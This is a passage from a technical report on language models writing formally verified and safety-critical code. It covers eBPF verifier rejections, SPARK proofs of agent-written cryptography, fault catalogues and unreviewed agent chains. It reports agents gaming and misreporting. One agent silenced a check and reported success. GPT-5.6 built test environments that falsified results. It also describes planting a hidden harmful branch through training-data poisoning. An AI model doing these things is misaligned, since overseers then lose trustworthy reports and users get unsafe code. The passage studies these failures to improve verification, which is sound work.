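Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example without a loop, recursion or heap allocation. The program writes two stack traces, which are lists of active function calls, into one buffer of 800 bytes. In simplified form:

```c
int used = bpf_get_stack(ctx, buf, 800, BPF_F_USER_STACK);
if (used < 0) { return 0; }
bpf_get_stack(ctx, buf + used, 800 - used, 0);
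```

The third argument is the maximum number of bytes the function may write. The second trace starts at `used` and can take up at most `800 - used` bytes, so it always ends within the buffer. The verifier records only that `used` and `800 - used` each lie between 0 and 800. It adds the two maximums, calculates that the write could reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

Jia and colleagues found 72 changes in three popular eBPF projects that developers had made only to get safe programs past the verifier. In 27 of these changes, the developers split or simplified a program to stay within the verifier's limits. BMC, a cache that needed two eBPF programs, ended up with seven.

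Most rejections are justified, though. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections from public reports and the kernel's own tests. In 191 cases the program had a bug. In the other 44, the source code was correct and the compiler, the environment or the verifier caused the rejection.

### How well language models write eBPF

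Some of the Vulcan team had earlier asked a model for 100 eBPF programs that control how fast a computer sends data over a network. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63 passed the verifier on the first attempt and another 19 after the model received the error messages. The most common mistakes were floating-point arithmetic, which the kernel does not allow, and missing checks for division by zero. Neither is related to the three bans. The accepted programs varied in quality, using between 23% and 98% of the available bandwidth.

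Newer models can write much larger eBPF programs. In *MorphSched*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to write complete schedulers, which decide which task runs on which processor. The model filled in four files within a fixed project structure. Of 69 attempts, 12 failed to compile or pass the verifier, 33 passed but missed their performance target, and 24 met it. These figures probably overstate the model's success rate, because the researchers counted one run per test case and chose a successful one where they could. Even so, poor decision rules were nearly three times as common as rejected programs.

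A scheduler can also reach its target by harming other programs. For example, it can make a web server respond faster by rarely running anything else. *Towards Agentic OS* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the verifier does not detect such starvation. MorphSched therefore requires background tasks to keep a set share of their normal throughput. In one test, the slowest responses of the database Redis became 22.8% faster while the competing task kept 89.2% of its throughput.

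Rejected programs are hard for models to repair because the error message gives the place where the verifier stopped, which may be far from the mistake. Zheng, Ji and colleagues gave three models 75 rejected programs. Qwen3.6 27B repaired 22 in one attempt with the verifier's own log, and 38 with a message that showed where the program stopped guaranteeing the fact the verifier needed. GLM 5.2 improved from 28 to 38, and a 3-billion-parameter model from 0 to 8.

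Zhang and colleagues observed that models repairing code repeatedly tend to keep adding redundant checks until it passes the verifier. These checks slow down code that the kernel runs constantly. When a series of repairs goes wrong, MorphSched returns to an earlier version and tells the model which approach to avoid.

### The trusted code outside the language

Software still needs arrays, stored data and long loops, so if a small language excludes them, they have to go into other code that someone else has to get right. Vulcan's library and Anvil's compiler have about 3,500 lines each, while Dwivedula and colleagues give lengths of 29 and 50 lines for two cache heuristics. Separating the code this way saves work if many programs share the same trusted code. For example, one 74-line template was used for all 32 cache settings. But a bug in a listener could affect every heuristic that uses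 it.

The same division might suit control software. The steering-fluid module that Frama-C could not verify in the previous section must store a timer's state between execution cycles. An engineer could write the timer and prove it correct once, and a model could write only the function that decides whether to show the warning. Nobody has tested this on a vehicle, and the result for cloud regions suggests it works less well when several decisions depend on one another.

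Code trusted to check other code can itself be wrong. Two research projects made eBPF accept more safe programs by having a solver outside the kernel prove what the verifier could not, such as that the second stack trace fits in the buffer. A checker inside the kernel then validates the proof. This method admitted thousands of programs that the verifier had rejected, but Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker's roughly 5,000 lines of C. The checker accepted some proof steps without validating them, and a forged proof could get an unsafe program into the kernel.

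Keel, which replaces the old checker, is also written in C, but it has a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs, never misuses memory and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. It is also 1.3 times as fast as the old checker. The proof assumes that the verifier requests a proof of the right condition, that the kernel's functions behave as specified, and that the C compiler is correct.

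## Case reports of agents writing code under a prover

The programs that passed verification in the Scania and FORGE experiments had at most a few hundred lines each. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports on coding agents that wrote about 76,000 lines of security software in SPARK, the subset of Ada built for proof. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, proved every obligation that arose from this code, but some of the code was still wrong. Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, explains how the faults were found.

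### How the agents worked

Philipp started with GPT-5.5 and switched to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and noticed no change in quality. Given a published standard or a plain-language description, the agent wrote tests first, then contracts and number types with narrow ranges, and finally the code with its loop invariants. After running the tests and GNATprove, it sorted each failed check by cause: a real bug, a missing contract, a weak loop invariant, a missing statement of what a procedure leaves unchanged, or a limit of the prover. It tried simple repairs, such as a narrower type or a more exact precondition, before giving the solvers more time.

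The agent loaded a file of instructions, called a "skill", on how to write SPARK code that the prover can handle. After each project, the agent added what it had learned to the file. A human supervisor chose between the agent's proposals, gave general direction and reviewed the results, but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps.

GNATprove was the strongest of four automatic checks. Known-answer tests compared the program's output with official values for particular inputs. Interoperability tests connected the program to independent software such as OpenSSH, a widely used program for secure remote login. Timing checks looked for secret data leaking through the program's running time.

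Two proof obligations were too hard for the automatic solvers, so the agent wrote those proofs in Isabelle, an interactive prover that checks each step. One was about byte positions in ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and the other was about swapping the rows and columns of an 8×8 block of bits.

### What the proofs cover

The collection has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proof obligations, including a human-written hash map (a lookup table) with 1,800 lines and 5,039 obligations. Agents wrote the remaining 75,900 lines, which account for 44,241 obligations.

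GNATprove proved most of the modules only free of run-time errors.

| Module | Strongest proof | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 (hash functions) | Functional correctness | Official test values |
| AES (encryption) | Functional correctness | Official test values, timing |
| X25519 (key exchange) | Functional correctness | Official test values, timing |
| ML-KEM and FrodoKEM (post-quantum encryption) | No run-time errors | Official test values, timing |
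| ML-DSA, XMSS and LMS (post-quantum signatures) | No run-time errors | Official test values |
| Certificate authority | Functional correctness for parsing, no run-time errors for signatures | Unit tests, use over TLS |
| IKEv2 (key exchange for private networks) | No run-time errors | Connections to strongSwan |
| TLS 1.3 and a chat client | No run-time errors | Official test values, connections to OpenSSL and matrix.org |
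| SSH transport | No run-time errors | Connections to OpenSSH |

For the functional proofs, the agent wrote a ghost model, a mathematical description that the prover uses and the compiler leaves out. The model for X25519 is arithmetic on whole numbers modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19. GNATprove proved that the fast code, which splits these large numbers into pieces, always gives the same result as the model. Philipp's team reached this level only where the mathematics was simple enough to model. For LMS, GNATprove also proved that the first signature made with a new key always passes the signature check, a result that falls between the two levels.

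For the post-quantum schemes and the network protocols, the evidence that the code computes the right result comes from tests. The network protocols also have no proof that they are secure.

The number of proof obligations is a poor measure of how much the proofs establish. The hash map makes up about 2% of the lines but 10% of the obligations, because its contracts describe its behaviour completely. The SSH code is twice as long as the hash map but has fewer than a quarter as many obligations.

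### What the work cost

Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than verifying comparable code by hand. He bases this on a single comparison, which he calls "illustrative only". A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable version of FrodoKEM and prove it free of run-time errors. The agents' version took about six hours of supervision, a factor of 40. Including the time for review and for building the skill lowers the factor to about 20.

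It covers one developer and one program, and neither version has a proof of functional correctness. It also leaves out computing time. ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and only €150 in model fees.

Part of the saving may depend on who wrote the contracts. At Scania, an engineer spent about two weeks per module writing and checking the specifications. Philipp's agents wrote their own, and a person only reviewed them, which is much quicker.

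### Defects that survived the proof

The FrodoKEM code contained a fault that the proof could not reveal. FrodoKEM encodes a message in a grid of 64 numbers. Its three sizes have messages of 128, 192 and 256 bits, so each number must carry two, three or four bits respectively. The agent's encoder always used two. This never causes an overflow or an access outside an array, so GNATprove did not report it. The code also passed the official tests for the smallest size, and only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

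In the SSH code, the agent swapped two inputs when it derived the encryption keys:

```
standard:   key = HASH(K, H, X, session_id)
agent:      key = HASH(K, X, H, session_id)
```

K is the secret that both sides share, H is a hash of the opening messages, and X is a letter that distinguishes each key. GNATprove proved every obligation, and the opening exchange with OpenSSH appeared to work because it depends on H and not on the derived keys. The first encrypted packet then failed to decrypt correctly.

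A test between two copies of the agent's program would probably have missed this fault, since both would have derived the same wrong keys. A contract specifying the correct input order would have caught it, but nobody had written one. If the agent had written a contract from the same misreading, GNATprove would have confirmed the wrong order.

A functional proof cannot rule out timing leaks, even with a perfect specification. The function below checks a 16-byte tag that shows a message comes from someone who knows the secret key.

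```c
int tag_ok(const uint8_t tag[16], const uint8_t expected[16])
{
    for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++) {
        if (tag[i] != expected[i]) { return 0; }   /* stops at the first difference */
    }
    return 1;
}
```

The function follows all three bans and always returns the right answer. But it takes slightly longer when the first byte is correct than when it is wrong. An attacker who can measure this difference can find the tag one byte at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts, instead of searching through 2¹²⁸ possible tags. A safe version compares all 16 bytes every time and decides only at the end. Both versions meet the same contract, so proving that a function meets it does not show whether the function leaks the tag through timing.

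Philipp therefore added two timing tools to the loop, and the agent's code had to pass them like any other test. TIMECOP looks for branches and memory accesses that depend on secret data. dudect runs the code many times and tests statistically whether its running time depends on the input. Both can miss a leak that their test runs do not trigger, so neither proves that the code is free of timing leaks.

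A proof can cover timing if someone states it as a separate property. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that language models wrote in assembly. It has proofs in the language Lean that its algorithms are correct and run in constant time. These proofs rely on formal descriptions of each processor family's instructions, so a mistake in one of them could still hide a leak.

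The agent sometimes silenced a check and reported success. Philipp concludes that an agent can be trusted only for properties on which it gets strong feedback, and that people have to review both the specification and the checks. The only task he abandoned was a short experiment in proving that P ≠ NP, an open problem. No tool could measure whether the agent was getting closer to a proof.

These cases show that code can pass every proof obligation and still be wrong, and they show which check exposed each fault. A failure rate can't be calculated from them, because Philipp chose them as illustrations and did not count all the defects that each check caught. His account also leaves out any faults that no check caught. Some such faults may well remain, since an agent wrote many of the tests and nobody audited them separately.

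Cryptography also has unusually good ways to catch such faults, because standards bodies publish test values and developers can connect their code to independent programs. The maker of a new brake controller has neither, so a fault like the swapped inputs could go unnoticed for longer.

### An Air Force service and a simulated rover

AdaCore, which sells the commercial version of SPARK, has published its own accounts of agents writing code under a prover. Their main author, Anthony Aiello, is the product manager for SPARK Pro. Because the company has an interest in good results, the failures it reports are more informative than its praise.

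In AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026), Aiello asked an agent to translate part of OpenUxAS, a drone-control platform from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, from C++ into SPARK. This part, which manages the drones' sensors, had no tests and hardly any written requirements, so the agent wrote both, partly by reading the C++ code. It then produced about a thousand lines of SPARK and compared their behaviour with the original's. Where the two differed, it usually changed the SPARK code to match the C++.

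This part went smoothly, and the tests reached 98% coverage. But when Aiello asked the agent to prove that the code had no run-time errors, it could prove almost nothing. He spent a couple of weeks, on and off, helping it prove much of the code.

Several obstacles came from how the agent had written the program. The central function had more than ten levels of nesting, including five nested loops. Aiello had the agent split it into small functions, each with its own contract, so that the prover could handle one step at a time. The agent had also copied general number types from the C++ code. Adding two arbitrary 32-bit integers may overflow, but adding two altitudes between 0 and 20,000 metres does not. The proof became possible after the agent worked out realistic ranges from the requirements, the message formats and the C++ code.

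Floating-point arithmetic was also an obstacle, because it needed many intermediate statements about the range of each result. SPARK's description of the sine function guarantees only a value between −1 and 1, which was not precise enough for one calculation. Aiello added a more precise statement and justified it in a comment, without a formal proof, so the final proof depends on that statement being true.

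The three bans exclude none of the features involved in these obstacles. They permit five nested loops with fixed limits, general number types, floating-point arithmetic and sines.

The biggest obstacle was a fault that the agent had copied from the C++ original. The code guarded incorrectly against a sensor that does not point at the ground, so it could calculate an almost infinite or even negative width for the strip the sensor covers. The comparison tests could not expose the fault because they took the C++ program's output as the correct result. The proof attempt aimed only to rule out run-time errors, but it exposed the fault because such widths fell outside the limits needed to prevent overflow. In Philipp's case, by contrast, tests revealed faults that the proofs had missed.

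Aiello later wrote that the agent finished the proof by itself once it had a first draft of a skill. The advice in that draft came from his work on this service, so the second attempt is weak evidence of how the agent would do on an unfamiliar program.

AdaCore's *MARS Rover GNC* (2026) describes a newer attempt that used a more developed skill. The task was to steer a simulated rover over uneven ground. The program's estimator predicts the rover's position every 40 milliseconds from the wheels and a gyroscope, and corrects the prediction twice a second with a satellite reading.

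The agent proved the estimator free of run-time errors in about four hours. It wrote about ten small lemmas, each stating that one calculation stays within its range. The prover could prove them individually but not inside the full calculation. The proof holds only if the position and its estimated uncertainty are within certain limits at the start of each step.

Aiello then wanted to prove that they always are. The difficulty is the same as with `slot` in the section on theory, where a proof about one execution cycle depended on what earlier cycles had stored. He planned to show that 13 predictions in a row cannot drift past the limits, and that each satellite reading brings the estimate back to a safe starting point. The argument works for exact numbers, but Aiello and the agent could not make it work for floating-point ones. In one approach, a test tool found a counterexample to a statement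 the proof needed. In others, the provable limits grew so much in a single step that they were useless over 13 steps.

They gave up and had the program check the limits at run time. If a check fails, the rover stops following its route and returns to its earlier mode of control. It was then easy to prove the rest of the steering code free of other run-time errors. Stopping navigation is acceptable for a rover, but an aircraft would need a safe alternative that can take over immediately. Aiello concedes that SPARK is poorly suited to the problem and that engineers have better mathematical methods for it.

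AdaCore also reports successes on easier material. According to AdaCore's *memcp* (2026), an employee's hobby project produced a memory store for AI agents, written in SPARK and proved free of run-time errors. An entry in AdaCore's *Content by M. Anthony Aiello* says that the proof took a week and that the AI had trouble where the program interfaces with code in other languages. GNATprove cannot analyze such code, so it relies on a contract that describes it. Philipp's collection has the same weakness in its network connections and random number source.

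In November 2026, AdaCore presented GNAT Foundry, which combines AI code generation with SPARK proofs. In the subtitle of *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, AdaCore promises that it "proves every line". How useful these proofs are to a customer depends on the contracts, since GNATprove had also proved every obligation for Philipp's faulty SSH code.

### Who writes the specification

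Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that if agents can write both code and proofs with little effort, most of the remaining human work lies in the specification. They wrote it for Runtime Verification, a company that sells such work. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software kit into formal models. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, so it doesn't settle whether the original program is correct.

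It is safest to have the specification written before the agent starts. In an AdaCore demonstration, the contracts for a binary search already existed, and the proof exposed mistakes in how the AI-written code handled unusual cases. In a larger example from the company's later posts, an AI wrote and proved three cryptographic algorithms, AES, SHA-256 and HMAC, without human guidance. It worked from specifications that the US National Security Agency had written in Cryptol, a language for describing cryptography. The AI could still have mistranslated them into SPARK contracts, but it did not have to interpret a standard written in English.

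Microsoft is creating such specifications for its own cryptographic library, which Windows uses. The first step, according to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, is to turn the public standard into an executable specification in Lean. Engineers can run this specification on the official test values before anyone proves code against it. A specification with the FrodoKEM mistake would fail these tests if the engineers tried all three sizes. The first release includes complete proofs for ML-KEM, which Philipp's agents had proved only free of run-time errors.

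Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications themselves. He also proposes having several agents write the same program independently from one standard, because they might not all misread it in the same way. However, models with similar training may share misreadings, and he has not tested the idea.

The requirements for control software usually belong to one manufacturer, and few people outside the company read them. If they are as unclear as Scania's were for the steering-fluid module, an agent has to guess what they mean, and a proof will then show only that the code matches that guess.

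### Proofs outside any safety subset

SPARK is less restrictive than the three bans, and Philipp does not report how much of his agents' code would also obey them. Many cryptographic algorithms already do, because they repeat a fixed number of steps on data of a fixed size.

Philipp and Aiello both attribute their progress mainly to narrow number types, precise contracts and error messages that the agent could act on. Aiello also credits small functions. A team could require all of these alongside the bans, but the bans alone would not provide any of them.

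Agents can also prove properties of code that follows no safety subset. Verified Garbage consists of assembly code, which has no types or structured loops to help a prover. It covers every algorithm that a popular Python cryptography library uses, on six processor families. Language models also wrote its specifications, which people reviewed. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code for 123 existing open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

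Philipp's proofs concern the SPARK source, so a compiler error could still introduce a fault into the program that runs. Proofs about assembly or compiled code avoid that risk, but someone has to describe the processor's instructions formally and check that description. A safety subset may still reduce the work a proof takes, but none of these reports measures that reduction.

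## Fault catalogues: which faults the bans can prevent

Researchers have collected hundreds of faults in model-written code and sorted them by type. Unlike Philipp's hand-picked defects, these catalogues give some idea of how common each type is, so they allow a rough estimate of how many faults the three bans could prevent.

### Faults in driving functions

*Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) gives a small catalogue of faults in driving software. The researchers, several of them from Volvo Cars, asked six language models to write Python code for four functions: braking above a set speed, changing to the lane on the right when another vehicle is in the car's lane, adapting speed to the car in front, and swerving into another lane to avoid a collision. Each model wrote 20 programs per function, 480 in all,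 and the researchers used a traffic simulator to run those that compiled.

GPT-4, the strongest model, wrote 20 working programs for braking but only one for swerving, and the other five models wrote no working ones for swerving. Current models would do better, but the kinds of mistakes are still informative. Most failures of the five weaker models were syntax errors or miscalculated outputs. Of GPT-4's 40 programs for the two hardest functions, three did not run, seven passed every test, and 30 ran but controlled the car wrongly.

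This C function combines three faults from the catalogue:

```c
void avoid_collision(const struct car cars[MAX_CARS], const struct car *ego)
{
    const struct car *lead = &cars[0];             /* assumed to be the car in front */
    int gap     = lead->position - ego->position;  /* centimetres */
    int closing = ego->speed - lead->speed;        /* centimetres per second */
    if ((closing >= 0) && (gap / closing < 1)) {   /* under a second to impact */
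        change_lane(LEFT);
    }
}
```

The function contains no recursion, heap allocation or loop. It divides by zero when both cars drive at the same speed, a case most of the models overlooked. A bounded model checker's built-in checks can find this fault.

The second fault is choosing the wrong car. CodeGemma's code often treated the first car in the simulator's list as the one in front. If that car is behind, `gap` is negative and the function may make the vehicle swerve for no reason. A tool can find this fault only if someone states that `lead` must be the nearest car ahead in the same lane.

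The third fault is a poorly chosen threshold, which made some of GPT-4's programs change lanes too late. Whether one second is enough depends on the car, the road and the regulations, none of which appear in the code.

### What the bans do about each type of fault

With a complete specification, a tool could in principle detect any wrong output, so the table uses "easier to detect" only for faults that a built-in check or a short assertion can expose. The bans make these faults easier to detect because they let the tool follow every path to its end.

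| Fault | Effect of the bans | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Memory leak or double free | Prevented | Check any pool that replaces the heap |
| Stack overflow | Prevented, if the stack fits the deepest chain of calls | Calculate that depth |
| Endless loop | Prevented | Choose a limit that suits the data |
| Access outside an array | Easier to detect | State which inputs are allowed |
| Overflow or division by zero | Easier to detect | State which inputs are allowed |
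| Missed corner case | Easier to detect | State the right result |
| Misread or forgotten requirement | Untouched | Compare the code with the requirement |
| Wrong unit, threshold or constant | Untouched | Look up the right value |
| Invented function or field | Untouched | Compile and link the program |
| Steps or messages in the wrong order | Untouched | Test against independent software |

Some faults that the bans do not prevent are easy to find by other means. A C compiler or linker reports a call to a function that does not exist, whether or not the code follows a safety subset. Unit errors are harder to find because C's number types do not record units. Nouri and colleagues' own braking requirement, as printed, gives the speed limit in metres per second squared, a unit of acceleration. The bans also would not have prevented the swapped inputs in Philipp's SSH code or the fixed two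 bits in his FrodoKEM encoder.

### How common each type is

An early catalogue lists none of the faults that the bans would prevent, such as leaks, stack overflows and endless loops. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) covers 333 faulty Python functions written by Codex, CodeGen and PanGu-Coder, three models older than ChatGPT. Two researchers labelled each function by hand and identified ten fault patterns. The most common were misread tasks (20.8% of labels) and missed corner cases (15.3%). Invented objects made up 9.6%.

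One of the patterns, which Tambon and colleagues call "prompt-biased code", could make code look more compliant. Such code works only for the example in the prompt. In one task, a function had to return each corner of a polygon together with its two neighbours. The prompt showed a polygon with four corners, so Codex wrote out four results. The code has no loop, so it satisfies the loop ban, but it fails for other polygons.

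Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, built a much larger catalogue from everyday software development. They searched GitHub for commits whose messages attributed a problem to an AI tool and confirmed 230 of them by hand. They added 453 exchanges from shared ChatGPT conversations in which the user or the model pointed out a mistake, and 185 passages from interviews with 20 users of AI coding tools. They identified 87 types of issue across the three sources.

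Functional correctness is the category that matters most for the bans. Its eight subcategories contain 365 labels, and one fault can have several. Two more labels, for missing resource clean-up, are included because they could be memory leaks, although they appear under performance. The following shares group these 367 labels by the effect of the bans.

| Effect of the bans | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
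| Prevented | Endless loops 1, missing clean-up 2; total 3 | 0.8% |
| Easier to detect | Corner cases 44, robustness 15, arithmetic 8, indexing 5, uninitialised data 5; total 77 | 21.0% |
| Untouched | Misused library functions 73, unsuitable algorithms 71, other data handling 67, missing features 49, other control flow 20, concurrency 7; total 287 | 78.2% |

The calculation excludes compilation errors, documentation, page layout, code style and similar issues, which have little to do with the bans. Including them would make the share that the bans don't address even larger.

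Several assignments are doubtful. The missing clean-up may concern files or network connections instead of memory, in which case the bans would prevent only the endless loop, or 0.3% of labels. Some missed corner cases crash the program, as when ChatGPT's code assumed that a list existed and it did not, but others produce a wrong result that can be detected only with a specification. Counting only indexing and uninitialised data as easier to detect would reduce the share of such labels to 2.7%, or 10 labels. Tools have built-in checks for data races, so one could instead keep the corner cases in this group and add the seven concurrency labels, which would raise its share to 22.9%.

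The catalogue probably understates what the bans would prevent in C. Many of its examples come from languages such as Python, Go and F#, which free memory automatically, so memory leaks and double frees are rarer. Jarrin and Antonie often found memory leaks and hangs when they ran model-written C. But even if the preventable faults were ten times as common in C, they would make up only 30 of 394 labels, or 7.6%.

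Developers also catch some kinds of faults sooner than others. Most of the labels come from conversations, where the user noticed the mistake before adopting the code. Commits account for 117 of the 367 labels, and these are faults that got into projects. The bans would prevent 2 of them (1.7%), make 36 easier to detect (30.8%) and leave 79 unaffected (67.5%). The bans could therefore help mainly with detection, for up to a third of the faults that reach a project, provided that someone states the properties to check.

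These shares also don't measure severity. A leak that stops a brake controller after a month is more serious than many wrongly sorted lists, and users may never trace such a failure to an AI tool.

### Human-written flight software

Misunderstood requirements were a leading cause of safety-related faults long before language models wrote code. In 1993, Lutz studied safety-related software errors found during integration and system testing of two spacecraft, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a blog post summarising the study, reports that about half were behavioural faults, in which the software did something other than what its requirements specified (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo). Most types of fault arose mainly because developers had failed to recognise or understand a requirement. In nearly half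 of those cases, a requirement was missing.

Lutz also found that 73% of conditional faults, which are nearly always wrong values in a condition or limit, were safety-related. The loop ban requires someone to choose more such limits, like the 64 readings and 1,000 polls in the compliant version of `collect`.

In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, classified 55 software failures in operation between 1962 and 2023, most of them in aerospace. In 40% of them, additional code could have prevented the problem. For example, the computers of F-22 fighters crashed in 2007 when the aircraft crossed the international date line. In 85% of the incidents, the software produced a wrong output instead of stopping. Fewer than one in five involved a programming mistake in the narrow sense.

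Of Prokop's 55 incidents, the closest to a fault the bans target is that of the Mars rover Spirit, which restarted repeatedly in 2004 because its memory was full. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost to an unprotected overflow, which a tool can check for. The bans would not have prevented the confusion of metric and imperial units that destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter. Memory failures may be rare in the catalogue because much flight software already avoided recursion and dynamic memory, so their small number does not show that the bans are useless.

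The percentages in the three collections cannot be compared directly because Lutz studied errors found in testing, Prokop studied notable failures, and Tufano and colleagues studied complaints about ordinary software. Each collection still shows that faults the bans cannot prevent are common, whoever wrote the code.

### When nobody checks the code

Agents can produce code faster than people can review it, and their use is spreading. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites an estimate that about 29% of GitHub repositories had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

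In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured what happens when an agent keeps working without review. They turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous request. Hidden tests graded every step, but the agent never saw the results.

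The ten agents completed 95% of requests on average when given one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67% of the chains. Small failure rates add up over a long chain. If each request has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of 20 correct results in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The agents got through 39% of the chains without a failure. After an undetected mistake, the next request failed about twice as often.

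Having another model review the code did not solve the problem. When asked whether a finished implementation was correct, the models were right 53% of the time. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

Telling the models only that they had failed an outside check, then allowing one repair attempt, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. In further tests of two models, one message naming the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds of the message without them. A counterexample from a bounded model checker would give even more detail.

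Failures in these chains most often happened because agents broke behaviour unrelated to the request, and the bans might be particularly useful against this. The old version of a function can serve as the specification for behaviour that should stay the same. If the old and new versions both have small loop limits and don't use the heap, a tool has a good chance of proving that they behave identically wherever the request required no change. Cuadron and Gupta did not test this, and someone would still have to state which behaviour should change.

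### Mistakes that look right

Newer agents also make mistakes that are harder to spot by reading. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) found that 5.5% of the statements coding agents made about the task while working were wrong, compared with 13.5% of those about the existing code and 14.7% of those about how their planned changes would behave. The agents mostly named real functions and fields but misjudged what these did. Such errors can pass unnoticed, whereas a compiler finds an invented name immediately. Of the 20 people Tufano and colleagues interviewed, 19 mentioned subtle bugs that are difficult to find by inspection.

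Restricted code may make it possible to check the beliefs an agent relies on. If an agent believes that a function never returns a negative number, the agent could write this as an assertion, and a bounded model checker could test it on every path. This would only work for beliefs the agent writes down.

Tests do not reveal a mistake that they share with the code. Suppose a warning must come on above 80 kilometres per hour, but the program measures speed in metres per second. A model may omit the conversion and compare the speed with 80, then write tests that expect no warning at 79 and a warning at 81. Both tests pass and cover both outcomes, but the warning stays off until the vehicle exceeds 288 kilometres per hour. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of an undetected mistake.

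Using a second model is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because different models tend to fail on the same tasks. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed on the same 16% of the 280 chains, and all ten completed another 16%. If their failures had been independent, the expected number in each group would have been less than one chain. Some requests are harder than others, so the agents may have failed on the same chains by making different mistakes. But Prokop cites a 1990 experiment in which programs that people wrote separately for the same specification also failed together far more often than chance would predict. Philipp's proposal to have several agents implement one standard would have the same problem.

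The agent must also be unable to tamper with the check. While building their benchmark, Cuadron and Gupta had GPT-5.6 repair faulty test environments, and accepted a repair if the original developers' code passed its tests in the repaired environment. An audit then found environments that falsified test results or treated the developers' code as a special case. The researchers discarded 32 environments and moved the final check into a separate container.

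### Code made harmful on purpose

Someone who can plant examples in a model's training data might teach it to write harmful code in certain situations. The result could be a branch that almost never runs, as in this function:

```c
int brake_force(int pedal, int odometer_km)
{
    if (odometer_km == 48213) { return 0; }
    return pedal * FORCE_PER_STEP;
}
```

Random tests would almost certainly miss the branch, but symbolic execution finds it immediately and produces a test with the odometer at 48,213. In larger programs, the bans help keep this search finite.

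However, the tool cannot identify the branch as unwanted. It reports a force of 0 for this input as it would report any other result. Legitimate code contains equally odd special cases. For instance, a fix for the F-22's failure might treat a longitude of 180 degrees differently from all others. Either an engineer has to check which requirement the branch serves, or someone has to specify that the force must be positive whenever the driver presses the pedal. A model checker will then report the branch as a violation of that specification.

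Code can be harmful without containing a suspicious branch. Setting `FORCE_PER_STEP` slightly too low weakens the brakes at every speed without adding a path, and tests that take their expected results from the code will still pass. In the Vulcan experiments, ordinary assignments altered the simulator's counters, apparently without malicious intent. An attacker who knows which checks a team runs can choose a fault that none of them covers, such as a wrong constant.
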